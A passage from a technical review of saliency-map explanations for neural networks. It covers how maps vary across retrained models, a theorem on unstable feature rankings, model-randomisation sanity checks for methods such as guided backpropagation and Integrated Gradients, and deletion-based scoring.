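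The table also includes the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps from the same trained model, which Arun and colleagues calculated as a baseline for a different test. A dash means the text gives no exact value.

| Task and method | Two InceptionV3s | InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | Same model, random pairs of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| Pneumothorax, SmoothGrad | 0.176 | – | 0.314 |
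| Pneumothorax, input gradient | – | 0.169 | 0.239 |
| Pneumonia, XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| Pneumonia, SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

XRAI was the most stable method on both tasks. For pneumothorax, however, two models' XRAI maps of the same patient were hardly more alike than one model's maps of different patients, which served as the baseline. SmoothGrad scored below the baseline on both tasks. XRAI's high scores are probably due partly to its segments, which depend on the image and not on the network, and its maps also changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Its pneumonia result is more convincing because it clearly exceeds the baseline.

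Arun and colleagues also used networks trained to locate disease as a standard for comparison. The outputs of two U-Nets, which learn to outline a pneumothorax from hand-drawn outlines, had an SSIM of 0.976. Those of two RetinaNets, which learn to draw boxes around pneumonia, had an SSIM of 0.802. The only retraining score above its standard was XRAI's for pneumonia. The result supports using a network trained to locate disease when that is the goal, but such networks set a demanding standard for an explanation. Both U-Nets learn to reproduce the same outlines, while a classifier's training doesn't specify which pixels to use. Most of a U-Net's output is also empty, and SSIM counts matching empty areas as perfect agreement.

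The study's main weakness is that it compared only two InceptionV3s per task. The published spread of each score describes differences between patients, so it doesn't show how much the score would change with another pair of models. It might change considerably, since for pneumothorax, SmoothGrad agreed better between the two architectures than between the two InceptionV3s. All of the classifiers also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so both InceptionV3s began with nearly the same weights. Models trained from scratch might agree even less.

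### Separating architecture from training

A low score between two architectures is hard to interpret without a score for two models of the same architecture. Ye and Farnia report both for ImageNet. The overlap columns again compare the 500 highest-scoring pixels, where chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.005.

| Networks and main difference | Gradient, SSIM | Gradient, overlap | Integrated Gradients, SSIM | Integrated Gradients, overlap |
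|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training procedures | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.259 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.249 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.172 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.208 | 0.041 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.268 | 0.053 |

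ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 agree almost as well as two ResNet-50s trained by different procedures. Most of the disagreement is therefore present even without a change of architecture, which cannot be seen from the score of 0.141 alone.

Swin-T is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, yet the SSIM between their gradient maps is higher than between those of two ResNet-50s. The networks in this comparison also differ in how they were trained, so the table cannot fully separate the effect of architecture from that of training. A cleaner experiment would train several models of each architecture with the same procedure and compare agreement within architectures to agreement between them.

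### The Rashomon effect

Many models can perform equally well on the same data, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. These models can reach nearly the same predictions in different ways.

Müller and colleagues compared both the predictions and the explanations of different models. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between two models' output probabilities was between 0.002 and 0.03, depending on the dataset. The explanations varied far more. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, the most important features often differed between two models. However, the Euclidean distance between the attributions themselves was small for gradient methods on the simpler tables. A study that reports only one measure could therefore make the same models look consistent or inconsistent, depending on the measure.

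Correlated features are one reason that models with the same predictions can rely on different inputs. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value. The models $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ then make identical predictions, but one relies mostly on $x_1$ and the other on $x_2$. More test data from the same source cannot show which model is better.

### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

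Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by importance. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features and allows no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

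By the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if two of the possible models order some pair of features in opposite ways. To prove this, suppose that model $f$ gives feature $j$ a larger attribution than feature $k$, and model $f'$ does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one higher, say $j$. A stable ranking must then place $j$ above $k$ for $f'$ as well. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if the ranking places $k$ higher.

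Collinear (strongly correlated) features can produce such a pair of models. If two features play exactly the same role in the data, exchanging their weights in a trained network gives a new network that is just as accurate but has their attributions swapped. A training procedure that treats all inputs alike is equally likely to produce either network, so each feature has an even chance of ranking above the other.

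The proof is correct but contains little more than its assumption: once two models disagree, no single ranking can match both. The practical question is how often trained models disagree, and correlation alone does not determine this. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' attributions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference between models. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a model reverses the usual order with probability

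$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Equal features have $\Delta=0$ and a probability of one half. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86. But age contributes about three times as much to the prediction, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. In a breast cancer dataset, by contrast, two measurements of tumour size (correlation 0.98) changed places in 48% of cases. Instability requires features that are similar in importance as well as correlated.

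### How common unstable rankings are

To look for instability, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models.

All of these models were boosted decision trees built with the XGBoost library, not neural networks. A dataset also counted toward the 68% if it had a single unstable pair, even if neither feature mattered much. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, and the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The figure therefore does not mean that 68% of published rankings are wrong.

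The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models can miss an unstable pair. However, it gives the chance of detecting one as 32% in one place and about 60% in another. The sample can also make a stable pair look unstable. If only 5% of possible models reverse a pair, a sample of 20 will exceed the 10% limit about 7.5% of the time. Among 30 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would probably exceed it.

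For neural networks, the evidence comes from one dataset. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the breast cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. With SHAP, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for XGBoost. When they ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on a single network with different background samples, only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks rather than from the explanation method.

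The 87% may still overestimate retraining instability because the paper's seeds also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When the researchers fixed both sets for XGBoost, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They do not report the same correction for the neural networks.

Caraker and colleagues also ran a smaller test on DistilBERT, a language model. They fine-tuned it with five seeds and ranked words by how much attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, but the full rankings were very similar, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.96. They call this result preliminary because attention weights are not SHAP values and the theorem's groups of correlated features do not carry over neatly to words.

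The survey also doesn't show how often image explanations are unstable, because it concerns the average importance of each column over a whole dataset, while a saliency map explains one image. The strong correlation between neighbouring pixels could help to explain the low ratios that Woerl and colleagues found, but neither study tested this.

### When variation is a defect

Whether a change after retraining counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a network to predict the course of a disease from tissue samples and uses saliency maps to find out which structures matter. The researcher is using the network only to study the tissue, and the disease does not depend on the random seed, so any part of the map that changes with the seed is noise.

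An engineer debugging a deployed network, however, needs a map that shows a hospital's mark on the film if that network relies on it, regardless of what other training runs would have learned. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have the lowest ratios because it follows each model's features closely.

Some uses fall between these two. Caraker and colleagues simulated a bank that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for its decision. The bank's data contained five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 models the bank used. Each reason could be correct for its model, but applicants who want to know what to change would get advice that depends on a random seed. Müller and colleagues point out that users may also lose trust if an update changes all of a system's explanations but not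 its accuracy.

If model A's map highlights the lung and model B's highlights the mark, hiding each region in turn and running both models can help show whether the models really differ. If A responds mainly to hiding the lung and B mainly to hiding the mark, the maps differ because the models do. If both respond in the same way, at least one map is misleading.

### Averaging over retrained models

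For someone studying the data, the simplest remedy is to average the maps of several models. Independent noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$ when $n$ maps are averaged, while the common part stays the same. The SNR therefore rises by $\sqrt n$, and reaching a target $t$ takes

$$n=\left(\frac{t}{\mathrm{SNR}}\right)^2$$

models. For SHAP on ResNet-101, with an SNR of 0.327, reaching 1 takes $(1/0.327)^2\approx9.4$, so 10 models. The table gives the numbers for this network on Imagenette.

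| Method | SNR of one model | Models for an SNR of 1 | Models for an SNR of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.327 | 10 | 85 |
| Input gradient | 0.444 | 6 | 46 |
| LIME | 0.982 | 2 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 3.171 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic for the noisiest methods because the average of 30 maps still contains some noise, which makes the signal look larger than it is. Even maps of pure noise would have a measured SNR of about $1/\sqrt{30}\approx0.18$. Subtracting this contribution lowers SHAP's value from 0.327 to about 0.27 and raises the required numbers to about 14 and 123. Woerl and colleagues write that averaging 30 networks lifts every value in their table well above 1, but after this correction the lowest, SHAP on VGG-19 with CIFAR-10, would reach only about 0.95.

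Retraining models can take a long time. Ye and Farnia needed up to 12 hours to train each ResNet-50 on 500,000 images. At that rate, 85 models could take six weeks of continuous training.

Rankings follow the same arithmetic. Caraker and colleagues average the absolute SHAP values of $M$ models, a procedure they call DASH. To put two features in the right order 95% of the time, it needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

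models. For the two tumour measurements, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. Yet the paper reports that errors disappeared with only 50, after a rate of 30% with 25. This is probably an artefact. The researchers had trained just 50 models in total, so if they drew each group without repeats, every group of 50 was the same and could not disagree with itself. The formula predicts an error rate of about 14% at that size.

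If two features are equally important, training more models will not establish an order between them, and they should be reported as tied. DASH gives up a complete ranking in this way to gain stability. This loses the order of the tied features in any one model, which someone debugging that model may need. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving such users the single model's SHAP values with a warning that they are unstable. They also suggest reporting the total for a group of correlated features. In the example with $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$, the individual weights swap, but their sum is 1 in both models.

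An average map can also combine features that no single network uses together. If half of the networks rely on the lung and the other half on the hospital's mark, the average map highlights both. Looking at the individual maps, or grouping similar ones, would reveal the split. As with SmoothGrad, the treatment of signs also matters, because opposite attributions cancel in an ordinary average but not in an average of absolute values.

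For some methods, a user can avoid the mismatch by deploying all the networks together and averaging their logits. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and exact Shapley values, the average of the networks' signed attributions equals the attributions of the deployed combination. This does not hold for Grad-CAM or for averages of absolute values, and running every network requires more computation for each prediction.

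Averaging also does not correct errors that all the models share. If every network has learned to use the hospital's mark, the average map will consistently show it, and a researcher could still mistake it for a sign of disease. Averaging does not correct faults in the explanation method either. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image whatever the network has learned, so an average over 100 networks would too.

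Ye and Farnia propose smoothing as an alternative that needs only one trained model. They averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image, with a noise level of 15% of the range of pixel values. For the two ResNet-50s trained on different images, smoothing raised SSIM from 0.163 to 0.227 and the overlap of the top pixels from 0.061 to 0.122. Both are still low, and the smoothed map moves further from the model's actual gradient as the noise increases. Bansal and colleagues found with ordinary and robust networks that smoothing can also make maps look more alike without making the models more similar, so smoothed maps still need to be compared across retrained models.

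## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the trained model

Saliency maps from retrained models can agree closely because the method ignores what the models learned. An edge detector, which traces sharp changes in an image's brightness, gives the same picture for every network because it doesn't use one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge detection with common saliency methods and found that some of the results looked very similar. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray of a child's bones, and the map for a network trained to estimate the child's age was nearly identical to the map for a network with random weights.

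### The two tests

A randomisation test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues' first test replaces the weights:

1. Explain an image with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer new random weights and explain the same image again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

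In a variant, they randomised a single layer and kept all the others, with similar results.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only memorise them, so it does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method reflects the relationship between images and labels, its map for this network should differ from its map for a network trained on the correct labels. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, calls this test extremely time-consuming because it requires training another model.

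Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 stages, and both tests on small convolutional and dense networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. They measured similarity using SSIM, Spearman correlation with and without the signs of the attributions, and a score that compares the directions of edges in two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all the average scores were within 0.005 of zero.

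The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed on any network, however many layers were random. The image-recovery result of Nie and colleagues explains this failure, and the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved explains similar failures of LRP's $z^+$ rule.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps changed as little as those of the two methods that failed.

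A small example shows how an untrained network can trace edges. The network slides the filter $(-2,1)$ along a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, applies a ReLU to each result and adds up the outputs. The results before the ReLU are −1, −1, 1, −3 and −3, so only the filter position that spans the jump from 1 to 3 is active. The gradient of the sum is therefore −2 and 1 at the two pixels beside the jump and 0 everywhere else. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar argument for a single layer with a 3×3 filter, where even the plain gradient behaves like an edge detector.

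### Opposite verdicts on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues repeated the first test on their InceptionV3 networks and reached the opposite conclusion about guided backpropagation. They set a threshold by averaging the SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps from the trained model. A method passed if the SSIM between its original map and the map from the fully random network was below this threshold. The reasoning is that a random network's map should resemble the original no more than another patient's map does.

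| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Threshold | Verdict | Pneumonia: SSIM | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.173 | 0.200 | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | Fail | 0.253 | 0.315 | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.230 | 0.212 | Fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | Fail | 0.324 | 0.600 | Pass |
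| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass | 0.369 | 0.542 | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | Pass | 0.234 | 0.299 | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | Pass | 0.494 | 0.564 | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail | 0.723 | 0.646 | Fail |

Guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 on pneumothorax, and Grad-CAM passed by 0.005. Their reported standard deviations, 0.076 and 0.106, give standard errors of about 0.011 and 0.015 for an average over 50 pairs. Another random draw of 50 pairs could therefore change either result from a pass to a fail.

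The threshold is one reason for the disagreement with the original study. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical limit, and their calibration gave about 0 for unrelated noise. By that standard, guided backpropagation's 0.355 is still high, but so are the scores of most other methods in the table. Arun and colleagues' threshold also varies between methods, and it is easier to pass for those that produce similar maps for every patient. After randomisation, guided Grad-CAM's pneumothorax maps resembled the originals more than the plain gradient's did (0.409 against 0.250). Yet guided Grad-CAM passed and the gradient failed, because their thresholds were 0.627 and 0.239.

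Arun and colleagues also judged the test only by its final stage, when the randomisation reached the lowest layer, whereas Adebayo and colleagues considered the whole sequence. In Arun and colleagues' experiment, guided backpropagation stayed above its threshold until that final stage. This late change fits Nie and colleagues' analysis, in which guided backpropagation recovers mostly edges when the first-layer filters are learned but the whole image when they are random.

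Scaling may also have contributed. Adebayo and colleagues normalised their maps to a fixed range, while Arun and colleagues describe theirs as raw. A random network can produce much larger or smaller gradients than a trained one. This difference in size lowers the SSIM of unscaled maps and could turn a fail into a pass. The treatment of signs and the randomisation scheme are unlikely causes, because both studies calculated SSIM on signed maps and randomised the same architecture from the top with weights from a truncated normal distribution.

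Another result casts doubt on guided backpropagation's pass. Arun and colleagues measured how well maps from trained and random networks matched the boxes that experts had drawn around pneumonia. For guided backpropagation, the match did not differ significantly between the two networks ($p=0.6$), so training had not measurably improved how well its maps located the disease. On pneumothorax, its maps did locate the disease better with the trained network. XRAI failed the randomisation test on both tasks, but it located disease better than any other saliency method, and its maps were better with the trained network than with the random one.

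### Signs and blank pixels

The first dispute concerned Integrated Gradients. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that trained and random networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018). They repeated the test on MNIST and traced the similarity to the use of absolute values and to blank pixels.

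With a black baseline, black pixels receive zero whatever the weights are, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Suppose a share $q$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the absolute values of the others are unrelated. The Spearman correlation is then about

$$\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2}.$$

If two saliency maps have the same blank pixels but are otherwise unrelated, their Spearman rank correlation is 0.86 when half of the pixels are blank ($q=0.5$) and 0.98 when 80% are blank ($q=0.8$). Sundararajan and Taly's simulation with random numbers also gave a correlation above 0.8 when half of the values were zero.

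Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It fell no further because both maps still contain the factor $x_i-x'_i$, so pixels far from the baseline tend to receive large values in both. Multiplying the same images by two sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the maps dropped to zero even with the black pixels included.

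Sundararajan and Taly show in their reply that the high correlation was not evidence that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights. The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues therefore reports correlations with and without signs. Its criticism of Integrated Gradients, that judging maps by eye is risky, still holds, because a viewer who sees only absolute values can mistake a random network's map for a trained one's. Sundararajan and Taly suggest showing positive and negative attributions in different colours, but they agree that researchers need to learn more about how people read such pictures. The sum of the attributions also approaches zero as the network becomes random, but rescaling each picture hides this useful signal.

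### Removing the input factor, and testing a transformer

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, calculated Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x_i-x'_i$ to test its effect. They randomised an Inception network from the top, ten times for each layer. The image remained visible in the maps calculated with the factor, while those calculated without it looked random from the third stage on and had about half the SSIM.

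For the same maps, however, signed Spearman correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. A researcher using SSIM could therefore conclude that ordinary Integrated Gradients fails the test, while one using signed Spearman correlation would conclude that it passes.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a transformer for text, after fine-tuning it to classify film reviews. Both versions passed, with a median cosine similarity near zero. They added up the attributions of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get one score per token, so positive and negative values largely cancelled. The embeddings also lack the visible structure that carries over from an image to its map. The image and text results each come from about ten examples, so they are better evidence about the cause of the problem than about how often it occurs.

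These results narrow the original claim about Integrated Gradients, because the similarity comes from the input factor, not the integrated gradient. However, removing the factor breaks completeness. Guided backpropagation still fails the test, because it has no such factor to remove. Comparing maps with and without the factor quickly shows how much of a heatmap comes from the image alone.

### Images with only one object

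Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can determine the test's result. In an MNIST image, a random network may respond mainly to the digit because the rest of the image is empty, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. Correct maps for the two networks could then look alike. The same applies to many ImageNet photographs.

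They therefore proposed to measure the effect of training over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr]\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The probability is the chance that image $x$ comes from task $t$.

One experiment paired small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group, here the espresso. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation and gradient maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps of a random network covered both pictures. In similar experiments with MNIST digits and added shapes, both methods highlighted whichever object the network had learned to use.

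These examples show that guided backpropagation depends on the weights in at least some tasks, so the original result is not universal. However, the evidence is a selection of pictures without similarity scores, and it does not show that guided backpropagation can separate classes. The network had no output for "baboon", so nobody could produce a baboon map and check whether the highlight moved. Training may simply have made the lower layers respond less to the irrelevant half of the image.

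The proposed measure is also easy to satisfy, because a method passes if its map changes on some of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this and conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

### Noise and the order of randomisation

Binder and colleagues raised two objections to using the randomisation test to rank saliency methods. They wanted to explain why guided backpropagation and several LRP variants had beaten gradient methods in their occlusion test but scored worse under randomisation.

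Their first objection is that noise improves the score. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which the test counts as an excellent result. Spearman correlation has the same weakness. Suppose half of the variance in a map is noise that changes whenever the network does. Its correlation with the new map cannot exceed about 0.5, even if the other half of the map doesn't change at all.

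The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve this difference. Binder and colleagues compare a group $L$ of strong activations with a group $S$ of weak ones, where each strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the probability that the weak group's exceeds it is at most

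$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right).$$

With groups of equal size and $K=5$, this is about 6%. With nine times as many weak activations, it is about 17%.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A faithful map should then change little. Transformers have skip connections around their attention and dense blocks, so the same caution applies to randomising a single one of these blocks.

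The objection is weaker when the entire network is random, because no learned layer remains to preserve anything. Binder and colleagues agree that a change in the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

They also advise against dividing a map by its largest value before comparing it with another. Suppose a map of 10,000 pixels has a largest value of 4 and a root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) of 1. If the largest value rises to 8, dividing by the maximum makes all the other pixels half as large as they would have been. Dividing by the root mean square, as they recommend, makes them only about 0.2% smaller.

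### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested these objections in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 and small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. On ImageNet, randomising a single layer reduced accuracy to chance (about 0.1%), whether randomisation started at the top or the bottom of the network. But the maps changed faster when it started at the bottom, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which had hardly responded to randomisation from the top, responded more to randomisation from the bottom. This supports Binder and colleagues' second objection, though the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

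Hedström and colleagues then proposed two new versions of the test. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes some of the noise that had helped gradient methods. The SSIM of these methods rose considerably, as Binder and colleagues' first objection predicts. But the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the removed noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

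Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the attributions in each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The score is the relative increase after all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the new one. An increase from 2 to 3, for example, gives a score of 0.5. The test needs only two maps per image and avoids the choice of layer order. However, entropy takes no account of where the values are. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel, the map would look completely different but the score would be 0.

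Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original order. A map of random numbers should rank last, but in some settings it ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP's $\epsilon$-rule.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by scoring each one from 0 to 1 on how consistently it behaved under small and large disturbances. In all 16 combinations of network and explanation methods, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original, but the smallest gain was 0.001 and no version scored above 0.74. All the saliency methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that they all pass the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues used a much stricter criterion, because they looked for substantial change.

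### How later studies use the test

Researchers still use the original test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers starting from the top or the bottom. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied three of these versions to a new method and found that the structure in its maps disappeared after the first layer was randomised, whether randomisation began at the top or the bottom. Agreement between the two orders is stronger evidence than a result from the top alone, because Binder and colleagues' second objection does not apply to randomisation from the bottom.

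Other studies use a weaker version of the test, randomising only the final layer. *LightX3ECG* (2022), which describes a system for classifying heart recordings, reports correlations with the original explanations on two datasets. They were 0.10 and 0.11 for its own version of Grad-CAM and 0.16 and 0.18 for SHAP. It counts both methods as passing and points out that its own has the lower score. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) argues that its new method passes because its correlation of 0.18 is much lower than the plain gradient's 0.30, even though Adebayo and colleagues had counted the gradient as passing. A lower correlation does not make an explanation better, since pure noise would score about 0, lower than every method in both papers.

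### What a pass or a fail establishes

Passing this test shows that the weights affect the map. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this sensitivity necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights would pass with an almost perfect score, but its maps would explain nothing. The result also applies only to the network and task tested. The plain gradient failed on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia, even with the same architecture and threshold rule.

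A failed test is informative only if the user has ruled out causes outside the method. The whole network should be randomized, the maps should keep their signs and share a common scale, and the result should hold for several random seeds. The test images should also contain more than one object, so that a correct map would be expected to change. If the map still hardly changes, it cannot show what the network learned, so engineers should not use it to debug the network and doctors should not use it to check the network's reasoning.

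Even then, the map may highlight the right region, as XRAI's pneumonia maps often did. But a doctor could not treat those maps' sharp outlines as evidence of what the network had learned.

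## Scoring explanations and comparing methods

A randomisation test can detect a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but it can't rank the methods that pass. Researchers compare those by scoring how well each method's maps predict the network's behaviour or match a known answer. The rankings often change in a second study because they depend on details such as the colour that replaces a deleted pixel.

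### Deletion, insertion and localisation

Deletion replaces an image's highest-ranked pixels first, and a faithful map should make the output fall quickly. A common score averages the fall over the first $L$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps. Reverse deletion starts with the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good map keeps the output high. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If both tests use the same fill, insertion passes through the same images as reverse deletion in the opposite order.

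The fill value that replaces pixels can change which map scores best. For the linear model $f=x_1+2x_2$ at the input $(0.9,0.6)$, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-c)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. With a black fill ($c=0$), replacing the first pixel lowers the output by 0.9 and replacing the second lowers it by 1.2, so the second should rank first. A grey fill ($c=0.5$) changes these drops to 0.4 and 0.2, which reverses the ranking. Integrated Gradients gives exactly these numbers if its baseline equals the fill, so a test that paints pixels black favors a black baseline.

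The order in which features are removed also matters. Let $f=\max(x_1,x_2)+0.5x_3$, with input $(1,1,1)$ and removed features set to zero. Map A ranks the features $x_1,x_2,x_3$, and map B ranks them $x_1,x_3,x_2$.

| Test | Map | Output after one removal | After two | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Deletion | B | 1.5 | 1.0 | |
| Reverse deletion | A | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
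| Reverse deletion | B | 1.5 | 1.0 | B |

Either of the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ can substitute for the other. Map A scores better on deletion because its ranking removes both early. Map B scores better on reverse deletion because its ranking removes the redundant one first, which doesn't lower the model's output. A paper that reports only one of these tests could rank either map first, depending on the test.

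Localisation scores compare a map with a region a person has marked. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's box. If the box covers 60% of the image, a random pixel lands there 60% of the time. Intersection over union divides the area where the map's region and the box overlap by the total area they cover. If the map's region is its top 10% of pixels and the box covers 40% of the image, no map can score above 0.25.

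These scores need no fill, but they measure faithfulness only if the network uses the annotated object. If a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's mark on the X-ray, a map that correctly highlights the mark fails the test, while a map that outlines the lung passes. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn against treating agreement with human annotations as faithfulness.

### Statistical reliability of the scores

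In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined how consistently such scores rank methods. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which reached 86% accuracy, and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images using gradient magnitude, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepSHAP. They also included an edge detector for comparison.

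They applied deletion and reverse deletion to up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. A third score, also called faithfulness, is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when pixels are changed one at a time. For each score, they tried replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and with random colours.

Gradient times input ranked first in deletion when pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. In reverse deletion, the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked highest and gradient times input ranked last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps score worse in deletion because painting an edge in the average colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible. They suggest that the same maps score better in reverse deletion because they give low ranks to large uniform areas,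 whose removal has little effect on the model's output.

The network's confidence also contributed. The network gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP did worse than random in reverse deletion, but both did better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of at most 0.8.

To measure consistency between images, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's $\alpha$:

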